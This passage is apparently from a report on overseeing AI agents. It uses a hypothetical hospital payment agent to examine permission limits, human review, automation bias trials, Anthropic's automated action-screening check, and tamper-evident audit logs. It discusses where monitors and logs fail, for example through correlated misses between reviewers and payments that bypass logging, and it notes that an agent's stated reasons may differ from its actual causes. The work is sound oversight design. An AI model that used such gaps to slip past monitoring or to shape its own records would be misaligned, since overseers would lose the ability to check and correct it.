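The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and the rule took effect for Knight in 2011. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would take a customer or the firm above a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Like the invoice agent's rules, the controls must cover both single orders and totals.

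The rule also requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and document the review, according to the SEC's adopting release in the Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

Automatic limits can stop a loss within a second, faster than any chief executive could. But they work only if someone has installed them in the right place, and the certification requirement gives the chief executive a reason to check that they are before anything goes wrong.

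Knight's certification did not achieve this. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the firm was compliant. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. In the reviews behind these signatures, Knight had largely listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After a separate error cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, the firm had fixed that problem but had not reconsidered its controls as a whole.

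Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The order was against the firm, not its chief executive. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, lists failures that continue, such as firms that let an exchange set their limits or cannot show which controls they reviewed.

A certificate would be more credible if the person signing it had seen the controls work. Before renewing the invoice agent's permission, the finance director could have staff submit a test payment of €10,001 and a batch that exceeds the daily limit, then use the stop command while other test payments are waiting.

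### Where limits fail

An agent can obey every limit and still do the wrong thing, as happened when the hospital group paid twice for the same gloves. The instruction to pay "valid" invoices did not define "valid". Muruaga says that *Bounded Agents* does not address whether a permitted action is the right one. Vague goals also make it hard to choose permissions. Booth and colleagues ask how an institution can grant an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. An owner can start with narrow permissions and add more when the agent gets stuck, but this means more interruptions at first.

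An agent that works through an employee's account inherits all of the employee's permissions, including any left over from a previous job. The accounts manager, for example, may be able to edit supplier details as well as release payments. The group may have tolerated that because it trusted the manager, but a misleading invoice could cause an agent using the same account to do both.

Chains of agents make limits harder to maintain. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to look up delivery notes. The second agent should receive no more authority than the first, and preferably much less. Muruaga describes an agent's authority as a set of permitted resources *R*, actions *A* and classes of data *D*, with a list *X* of prohibited combinations. When agent 1 delegates to agent 2, whose own role has limits too, the result is

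(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent therefore gets only the resources, actions and data that both sets of limits allow, and it must obey every prohibition in either set. If the invoice agent can read and pay but its helper's role covers only reading, the helper can only read. *AIP* (2026) builds a similar rule into signed records, so a handover that widens authority fails the check.

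When an agent delegates spending to helpers, they all have to draw on the same total. Limiting each helper to the original agent's authority is not enough. If an agent with €60,000 left gave three helpers a limit of €60,000 each, together they could spend €180,000.

Such designs are hard to apply between organisations. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every system in a long chain trace an agent's authority back to a person. Systems also describe permissions differently, so software cannot always detect whether a handover has widened them. AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between agents. Stopping a chain is also difficult, because one agent may work for several others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, that can revoke one line of authority while leaving a shared agent available to anyone whose own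 line is still valid. Until such systems are in general use, the hospital group would be prudent to prohibit its invoice agent from delegating to agents outside the group.

Some actions cannot be reversed. Stopping an agent prevents further payments but does not recover money already sent, and an agent that has emailed patient records to the wrong address cannot retrieve them. Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), on AI systems that move equipment or patients, argues that a system's authority should depend on both its competence and how well people can recover from its failures. Staff must be able to detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and the possible harm must be limited. If a system that repositions patients does not meet these conditions, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse to use it.

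An institution can sometimes make an action easier to reverse by delaying it. The hospital group could hold an agent's first payment to any new account for 24 hours to give staff time to cancel it. A delay would not help with an urgent injection, so the hospital has to get that right before anyone gives it.

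## Human approval and review

The hospital group paid twice for the same gloves. Its agent had obeyed every limit, and the accounts manager had approved the second payment. A person can check an agent's work before it acts, while it is running, when something unusual comes up, or afterwards. The protection this gives depends on how many of the agent's errors reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer notices.

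### Four forms of review

Approval before an action can prevent an irreversible mistake, but it makes the agent wait and takes up the most staff time.

Live monitoring causes no delay, but the person watching must notice a problem before the harm occurs. Baum and colleagues, drawing on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automation, say monitoring is the hardest part of the job to sustain, because people's attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Knight Capital's staff also had a screen to watch, but the losses grew faster than they could react. Some users still move towards monitoring as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a study by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that experienced users of its programming agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent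 more often.

In review of exceptions, a person checks only the actions that meet an approval trigger. This saves a lot of time, but someone has to predict which actions are likely to go wrong. For example, the invoice agent's €10,000 trigger misses duplicate invoices for smaller amounts.

In later sampling, a reviewer examines a selection of completed actions. The hospital group may still be able to recover a mistaken payment by then, but it cannot undo a wrong injection. If the selection is random, the institution can also estimate how often the agent errs, including in ways that nobody thought to write a trigger for.

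Sampling is also the best way to find a fault that no single action reveals. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent that handles a research head's correspondence also declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone approving the refusals one at a time would probably agree with all of them. The head would see the problem only by reading the week's refusals together, so a sample should sometimes be a complete run of work instead of scattered items.

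### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to read the documents. If a payment takes three minutes to check and the queue allows twenty seconds, the accounts manager cannot check it properly before approving it. The reviewer also needs to know what an error looks like. An accounts clerk who can recognise a duplicate invoice would not recognise a dangerous dose of a drug.

A person reviewing a payment proposed by an AI agent needs evidence that does not come from the agent. The agent's summary can make sense and still be false, so the reviewer must be able to check it against the purchase order and payment history. The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse the payment, and the payment software must treat a refusal as final unless someone with higher authority overrules it under their own name.

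Finally, refusing must not count against the reviewer. If a manager measures a clerk by invoices cleared per hour, every query lowers the clerk's score. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends heavily on relationships among the people around a system. A junior employee with a formal right to refuse may still hesitate if the finance director complains about delays.

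*From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety in healthcare AI, cites work with a similar list: a clinician needs the relevant knowledge, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene.

The consultancy Deloitte suggests in *AI Workforce Transformation* that banks track how often reviewers override a system and treat a persistently low rate as a warning. It offers hypothetical cases but no data. A low rate may mean that reviewers are approving decisions without thinking, or that the agent is usually right. To find out which, an institution can occasionally add fake payments with known errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

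### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). It also specifies whom deployers must put in charge of that oversight (European Commission, *Article 26*).

| What a reviewer needs | What the two articles require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
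| Time | Deployers must give overseers the "necessary support". | How long a reviewer should have for each case, and how many cases are too many |
| Competence | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training. The provider must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limitations. | How much competence a given task requires |
| Independent evidence | The provider must enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, taking account of the tools available. | Whether the overseer sees any evidence from outside the system |
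| Authority to refuse | Overseers must have authority, and must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and halt the system safely. | Who may overrule a refusal |
| No penalty for refusing | Neither article mentions this. | Whether an employer may reward speed alone |

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 imposes no similar duty for other uses of AI, so a hospital could assign a single doctor to an emergency triage system and show that doctor only the system's ranking and stated reasons.

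Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so monitoring, triggers or sampling may be enough in some settings. It also sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch for oversight to count as effective. Baum and colleagues read the duty to detect "unexpected performance" as covering patterns across many actions, as in the case of the refused students. This reading is sensible for agents, though the text does not state it.

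A deployer cannot avoid these duties by adding a human approver. Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for.

Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Awareness is easy to provide, but trials with trained doctors suggest that it has little effect by itself.

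### A day's payments

Suppose the hospital group extends its invoice agent to all its sites and raises the daily limit to match. The agent now makes 2,000 payments a day, and 1% of them, or 20, are wrong. Each review takes three minutes, so reviewing every payment takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than thirteen people.

Let *N* be the number of payments, *p* the share that are wrong, *s* the share of the wrong payments that reach a reviewer, and *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches. The number of errors left is

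*N* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *d*)

If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Hours a day | Errors that reach a reviewer | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every payment | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| Review a random 5% | 5 | 1 | 19.4 |
| Review payments that meet a trigger, if triggers capture 70% of errors | 5, if 100 payments meet a trigger | 14 | 11.6 |

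Random review at this scale prevents almost no errors. Reviewing payments flagged by triggers prevents many more in the same five hours, but only if the triggers are precise. In the table, one flagged payment in seven is wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall. If cruder triggers flagged 400 payments to capture the same 14 errors, review would take 20 hours. Even a perfect reviewer would not catch the six errors that met no trigger.

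Reviewing the other 1,900 payments as well would take 95 more hours and catch 3.6 more errors. With the costs assumed earlier (€2 for a review, €2,000 for an error and €50 for each correct payment that a reviewer wrongly blocks), this would cost about €4,000 and save €7,200. Full review could therefore be worthwhile, but only if reviewers still catch at least a third of the errors when there are only six in 1,900 payments. The hospital group would do better to improve its software first, since a program can compare every new invoice with every old one in seconds.

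### What a clean sample proves

Reviewing a random sample of payments may prevent few errors, but it can be used to estimate the error rate. If an auditor examines 250 randomly chosen payments and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be above zero, but the auditor can calculate an upper limit for it at a chosen confidence level.

If each payment has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and the payments are independent of one another, the chance of finding no errors in *n* payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

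(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 payments, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. At 2,000 payments a day, a sample of 250 with no errors is compatible with up to 24 errors a day. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test about 8% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 payments with no errors, or 150 hours of work at three minutes each.

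The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, the audit shows only that *p* × 0.6 is below 1.2%, so the upper bound on *p* rises to 2%.

When the model changes, the auditor has to draw a new sample. The 250 clean payments came from the old model, and the new one has its own *p*, which may well be lower but which the old sample cannot bound. Changed instructions or a new tool can also make a new sample necessary.

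A change of patients can also shrink the relevant sample. Suppose a hospital checks 250 of an agent's dose recommendations and finds no errors, but only five of the patients had kidney disease. If the hospital then uses the agent in a kidney clinic, the relevant sample is five. The approximation is poor for a sample that small, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the error rate. The checked cases may also not be independent. If 200 of the 250 invoices came from one supplier and followed one template, the auditor has learned a lot about that template and much less about the others.

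### Doctors and wrong advice

The 60% in these calculations is invented. Medical trials provide better evidence of how people respond to wrong advice from a machine, although most test advice rather than actions by an agent.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites another older study, a randomised one of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became less accurate by 11.3 percentage points when the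 AI was systematically biased. Adding visual explanations made no significant difference.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. This training should have made them harder to mislead. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. Because half of the misled group's cases came with sound advice, the effect on the other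 half was probably larger than the average suggests.

Sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 of their errors but abandoned 23 correct answers.

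In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some physicians may have judged the citations supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, the result is a good reason to insist on independent evidence. The system chose both the answer and the sources, so a reviewer who reads only those sources has not looked for evidence against the answer.

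*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. Experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as the others, but their estimates ended up further from the truth.

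*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI model. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted the model's error. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists adopted about one in ten of its errors. That is a much better record than the mammogram readers', but the total harm also depends heavily on how often the system is wrong.

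*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in real consultations at the clinic it studied were copying a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, but the comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

The experiments use far more errors than a good system would make, with mistakes in three of six recommendations or 12 of 40 suggestions. This inflates the average harm. It could also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be with a good system, because someone who sees an error in every second case has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in a hundred.

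### When users approve an agent's actions

Most of the evidence about agents themselves comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Some of those rejections will be a matter of taste, though people still seem to engage more with one substantial decision than with dozens of small ones.

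Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers might also have taken more care if they had been protecting their own code. Yet this hardly explains the fall within sessions, because the kind of task stayed the same throughout. In the payments example, a reviewer who caught 60% of the first errors and 5% of later ones would be well short of the one-third needed to make full review worthwhile.

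### People and AI together

Reviewers might still help if they contribute knowledge that the system lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by pooling 106 experiments that predate current agents. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI and worsen results where the AI was better.

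Later medical trials, several of them summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), fit this pattern fairly well. In one randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) had the AI give either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better with both arrangements than with conventional resources, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

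A reviewer who catches a few fatal errors may still be worth having, even if the reviewer and the system together score no higher on average than the system alone. But when the system is more accurate than the reviewer, an institution cannot assume that adding the reviewer improves safety. It has to count both the errors the reviewer prevents and the errors the reviewer introduces.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. Banks still describes human oversight in 2026 as important but unreliable, and regulated financial firms have reported the same problem.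 Green's evidence requirement is practical for payments, where firms can plant errors and measure within weeks how often reviewers catch them. It is harder to meet for grave errors that rarely occur and that nobody can safely plant in live care.

### Oversight in advance

One reply is that reviewers are looking at the wrong moment. The instructions that Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to set beforehand, and to revise after inspecting the agent's work, have four kinds of content. For the invoice agent, these could be:

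- the purposes, such as paying valid invoices on time;
- the boundaries, such as approved suppliers and existing accounts;
- considerations for cases that the rules do not settle, such as the harm that late payment does to a small supplier;
- the conditions for referring a matter to a person, such as an unfamiliar type of invoice.

In the example of the refused meetings, the head of the research group had never written down that students come first, and discovered this by seeing the pattern. Baum and colleagues expect this to happen often, so they treat the instructions as something to improve with each round and do not ask anyone to foresee everything.

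They identify four ways it can fail. The instructions may be incomplete, the software may not convert them into a form the agent can use, the agent may not follow them, or nobody may read the record afterwards. For the most part, the person in charge is responsible for incomplete instructions and unread records, and the provider is responsible for the other two failures.

The proposal has two advantages over approving each action. It focuses people's effort on a few large decisions, which Claude Code users appear to take more seriously, and it gives the reviewer a standard for judging a week's work. But it is a philosophical account, and Baum and colleagues do not report a trial of it.

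This approach can also miss errors, because written conditions for referral are triggers, and the hospital group's triggers missed six errors a day. The finance director can find such errors only by sampling payments that met no trigger, which takes time and careful reading. Baum and colleagues concede that the approach demands a lot of the person in charge, and that a person without support will fail even with good software.

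Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that instructions and inspection records may create an illusion of control, in which an institution produces the documents but nothing changes. They think their requirements make the illusion easier to spot but cannot prevent it. Their definition of control suggests a test, because a system responds to a reason only if a different reason would make it behave differently. The finance director could change one instruction, for example by telling the agent to pay small suppliers within ten days, and see whether the payments change. If they do not, the document is not controlling the agent. If no available system can pass such tests, Baum and colleagues want the institution to postpone using the agent.

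Oversight in advance is therefore a good replacement for much routine approval, but people still need to review a sample of the agent's actions afterwards and approve serious, irreversible ones beforehand.

### AI systems that screen the work

Another response is to have an AI system do the reviewing, since it does not get tired and can examine all 2,000 payments. Anthropic's automated check reviews each action that Claude Code proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

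In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic does not give the share of legitimate commands that the check blocked, which is needed to work out whether the check saves money. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

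AI can also direct a person's attention instead of replacing it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, coloured according to the average rating of three AI models from different families. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure.

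Both uses depend on the screener making different mistakes from whatever it checks. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing. Developers often train AI models on similar text with similar methods, so some overlap in their mistakes is likely. A second copy of the same model is the worst choice for a screener, and a model from another family is probably better.

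People and AI can also miss the same things, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of this. Testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it missed. The commands that were hard for the software were apparently hard for people as well. If every command had gone to both, they would together have stopped 943 instead of 937, assuming the testers would have been just as careful knowing that the software had already approved a command.

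A different kind of check helps more than another reviewer looking at the same screen. For the invoice agent, that could be a phone call to the supplier, a delivery record from the warehouse or a program that compares invoice numbers. The finance director should also have someone examine a random sample of the payments the screener passed, because the number of errors it blocked does not show how many it missed.

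## Records that let others reconstruct an action

An auditor usually samples the invoice agent's payments after the money has gone, and has to rely on the audit trail. The trail should let someone who was not there establish which agent and version acted, who authorized it to act, what information and tools it used, which rules applied, who approved the action and what the result was.

### One disputed payment

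Suppose the hospital group asks the glove supplier to return the second €18,400 payment, and the supplier replies that the second invoice was for a second delivery. The table shows a hypothetical record of that payment.

| Question | Entry in the record | What the group loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Invoice agent, model version 4.1, instructions of 2 September | It cannot find other payments by the same version, or tell whether an update has since fixed the fault. |
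| On whose authority? | Finance director's permission, valid from 1 September to 30 November | It cannot show that the agent was allowed to pay suppliers that day, or who set the limits. |
| With what information? | Invoice 2207, purchase order 518, delivery note 866; no search of earlier payments | It cannot show which delivery the agent thought it was paying for. |
| Under which rules? | Approved supplier: yes. Account on file: yes. Above €10,000: yes, so send to a person | It cannot tell whether the checks ran. |
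| Through which tools? | Document store, then payment software | It cannot rule out that the payment took a route without checks. |
| With whose approval? | Accounts manager, 14:12:40; copy of the approval screen, open for 19 seconds | It cannot tell who approved the payment, when, or what that person could see. |
| With what result? | Bank confirmation at 14:12:43: €18,400 to the account on file | It can show that the agent tried to pay, but not that the money left. |

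The delivery note is central to the dispute with the supplier. If the record of the first payment lists the same note, the supplier has probably billed one delivery twice, but the group owes the money if the supplier can prove a second delivery. The copy of the approval screen matters more to the accounts manager, because it shows whether the earlier payment was visible.

The record should include copies of the documents as they were when the agent acted. If it only links to the supplier file and someone later edits that file, the auditor will see information that the agent never had. The record should also include any reasons the agent wrote down, but auditors should treat them as evidence of what the agent wrote, which may differ from what caused the payment.

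### Measuring an audit trail

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides auditability into five dimensions and proposes two measures for each. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Dimension | Measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each recorded action | An entry shows that the agent made a payment but omits the amount. |
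| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows; how much of the run is missing | The record shows two payments of €9,200 but not the blocked attempt to pay €18,400 just before. |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can check from the record; delay before a breach becomes detectable | An approval has no time, so it may have come after the payment. |
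| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; average length of the chain recovered | The record names a helper agent but not the agent that gave it the task. |
| Evidence integrity | Strength of protection against changes; time needed to verify it | An administrator can edit an entry without leaving a trace. |

Of the two measures of action recoverability, coverage detects missing log entries and the second detects incomplete ones. If an agent takes 40 relevant actions and the log contains 36 of them, coverage is 90%. If each entry contains only four of the eight details an auditor needs, the second measure is 50%. Logging the four missing actions in equally incomplete entries would raise coverage to 100% but leave the second measure at 50%.

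An auditor checking an agent against a rule can find that it complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record does not contain enough to decide. For example, to check the rule that a person must approve any payment above €10,000 before it goes out, the auditor needs the amount, the approver and the times of approval and payment. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a required detail, an auditor cannot decide whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

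An institution must therefore decide what to record before the agent starts work. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* reports that some banks build agents first and try to add controls later, when the pressure to expand is greatest. Deloitte sells advice on this and gives no figures, but its warning is consistent with the proof, since nobody can recover a detail that left no trace.

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of tests. They scanned six open-source agent projects with a program called Agent Audit, which reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are indirect evidence about audit trails. The count may also be too high, because when they scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

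The second test is more useful to an institution designing a log. Software called Aegis intercepted agents' tool calls, then allowed them, blocked them or referred them to a person, and wrote a protected record of each decision. It stopped all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so speed is a poor reason to go without such records. But Aegis reliably recorded only which component made each call, not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

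The third test concerned missing logs. A method called implicit execution tracing hides statistical signals in the text that each agent writes, so that an auditor with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. With all the agents' identifiers removed, it scored only 22% to 24% on a separate measure of attribution to agents, though rival methods scored at most 4%. Its score there is too low to hold anyone responsible on this evidence alone, and the method works only if someone installed it beforehand.

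Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and have not fully audited any single working system. They leave each institution to decide what scores are good enough.

### Hash chains

An audit trail is weak evidence if the institution under investigation can quietly edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function *H* turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a good function makes it infeasible to find another text that gives the same one. In a hash chain, the software joins each new record to the previous hash and calculates

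*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *record*ᵢ)

The symbol || means that the software puts the two pieces of text end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

A toy hash chain computes each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the payment amount in euros, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. After three payments, an employee changes the second amount from €18,400 to €9,950 to hide that it needed approval.

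| Payment | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,200 | 200 | €4,200 | 200 |
| 2 | €18,400 | 800 | €9,950 | 350 |
| 3 | €7,650 | 250 | €7,650 | 100 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 350 for the second payment, but the log contains 800. If the employee replaces the 800 with 350, the third hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later hash.

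Anyone who can edit the whole log can easily recompute its hashes, because the hash function is public. The hospital group therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where the employee cannot change it. If it sends that hash to an outside auditor every evening, the auditor will have the hash 250 on file, while the rewritten log will end in the hash 100.

The toy function is far too weak for real use because changing €18,400 to €8,400 would leave the second hash at 800, and nobody would notice. Aegis uses SHA-256, a standard function designed to prevent such coincidences.

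Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can change entries undetected. At level 1, the log accepts only additions, but no hashes connect the entries. Level 2 links them in a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system. If the hospital group held the signing key, it could still rewrite its log and sign it again, so the outside copy remains useful. Signing an old log also cannot prove that nobody changed it before the signature.

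### What a hash chain does not reveal

A hash chain shows whether a record has changed since the software wrote it, but not whether the record was true. If faulty software logs an approval that an accounts manager never gave, the false entry will still pass the chain's check. An auditor can compare the entry with evidence from other sources, such as login records or a statement from the manager.

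The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent makes a payment that bypasses the logging software, the next logged payment follows the last recorded one and every hash still matches. Comparing the log with the bank's statement would expose the omission, because the statement would list a transfer with no matching record. The comparison should also look for logged payments that never reached the bank, since those are faults too.

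A shortened log can also look intact. If the employee deletes the third payment, the remaining hashes are 200 and 800, and both are correct. Only someone who knows the chain should end in 250 can tell that a record is missing. With one copy each evening, an employee could still delete the current day's records. Hourly copies would reduce the exposed period to an hour.

The agent must not be able to choose which of its actions to log, so the logging software should run outside its control. Someone other than the agent's administrator should hold the copies of the logs.

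### Sixty-three public artifacts

Even a complete and well-protected log may be of little use to someone who needs a mistake corrected. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what the public can learn about logging and correction. They chose 63 sources from 2020 onwards that describe in some detail how agents operate. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

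One researcher classified each control as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. A control counted as present only if there was explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise what it did. For example, a checkpoint had to come before a consequential action, and a general promise of human review was not enough. Retrying a task did not count as recovery.

| Control | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
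|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from mistakes | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The public can learn much more about what agents do than about how people stop, check or repair their actions. The only clear example of a way to challenge an action came from general work on contestable AI, not from a description of a working agent. The pattern was broadly the same in research papers and in other sources.

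The size of the gap depends heavily on where the researcher drew the line between "present" and "partial". Checkpoints were clearly present in only six artifacts, but at least partly visible in 46. Independent checking and recovery were each at least partly visible in 40. A more lenient researcher could have reported a much smaller gap, and no second researcher classified the artifacts independently.

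Shi and DiFranzo say that these figures do not show how common the controls are in deployed systems. A bank may have an excellent procedure for reversing payments and never publish it, and a research paper about how well an agent books flights would probably not describe a complaints office. The sample also favours detailed sources, so it does not represent all agents. The figures could also overstate the controls, since a company can document one that fails in practice. An auditor therefore has to inspect and test the deployed system.

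The study identifies a problem that builders of logs can easily overlook. A programmer may be able to learn everything about an action from its trace, while the person it affects cannot even find out that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that each action have an identifier that the affected person can quote, and a named organisation to review any challenge. The glove supplier could then dispute a particular payment without access to the hospital group's systems.

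### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

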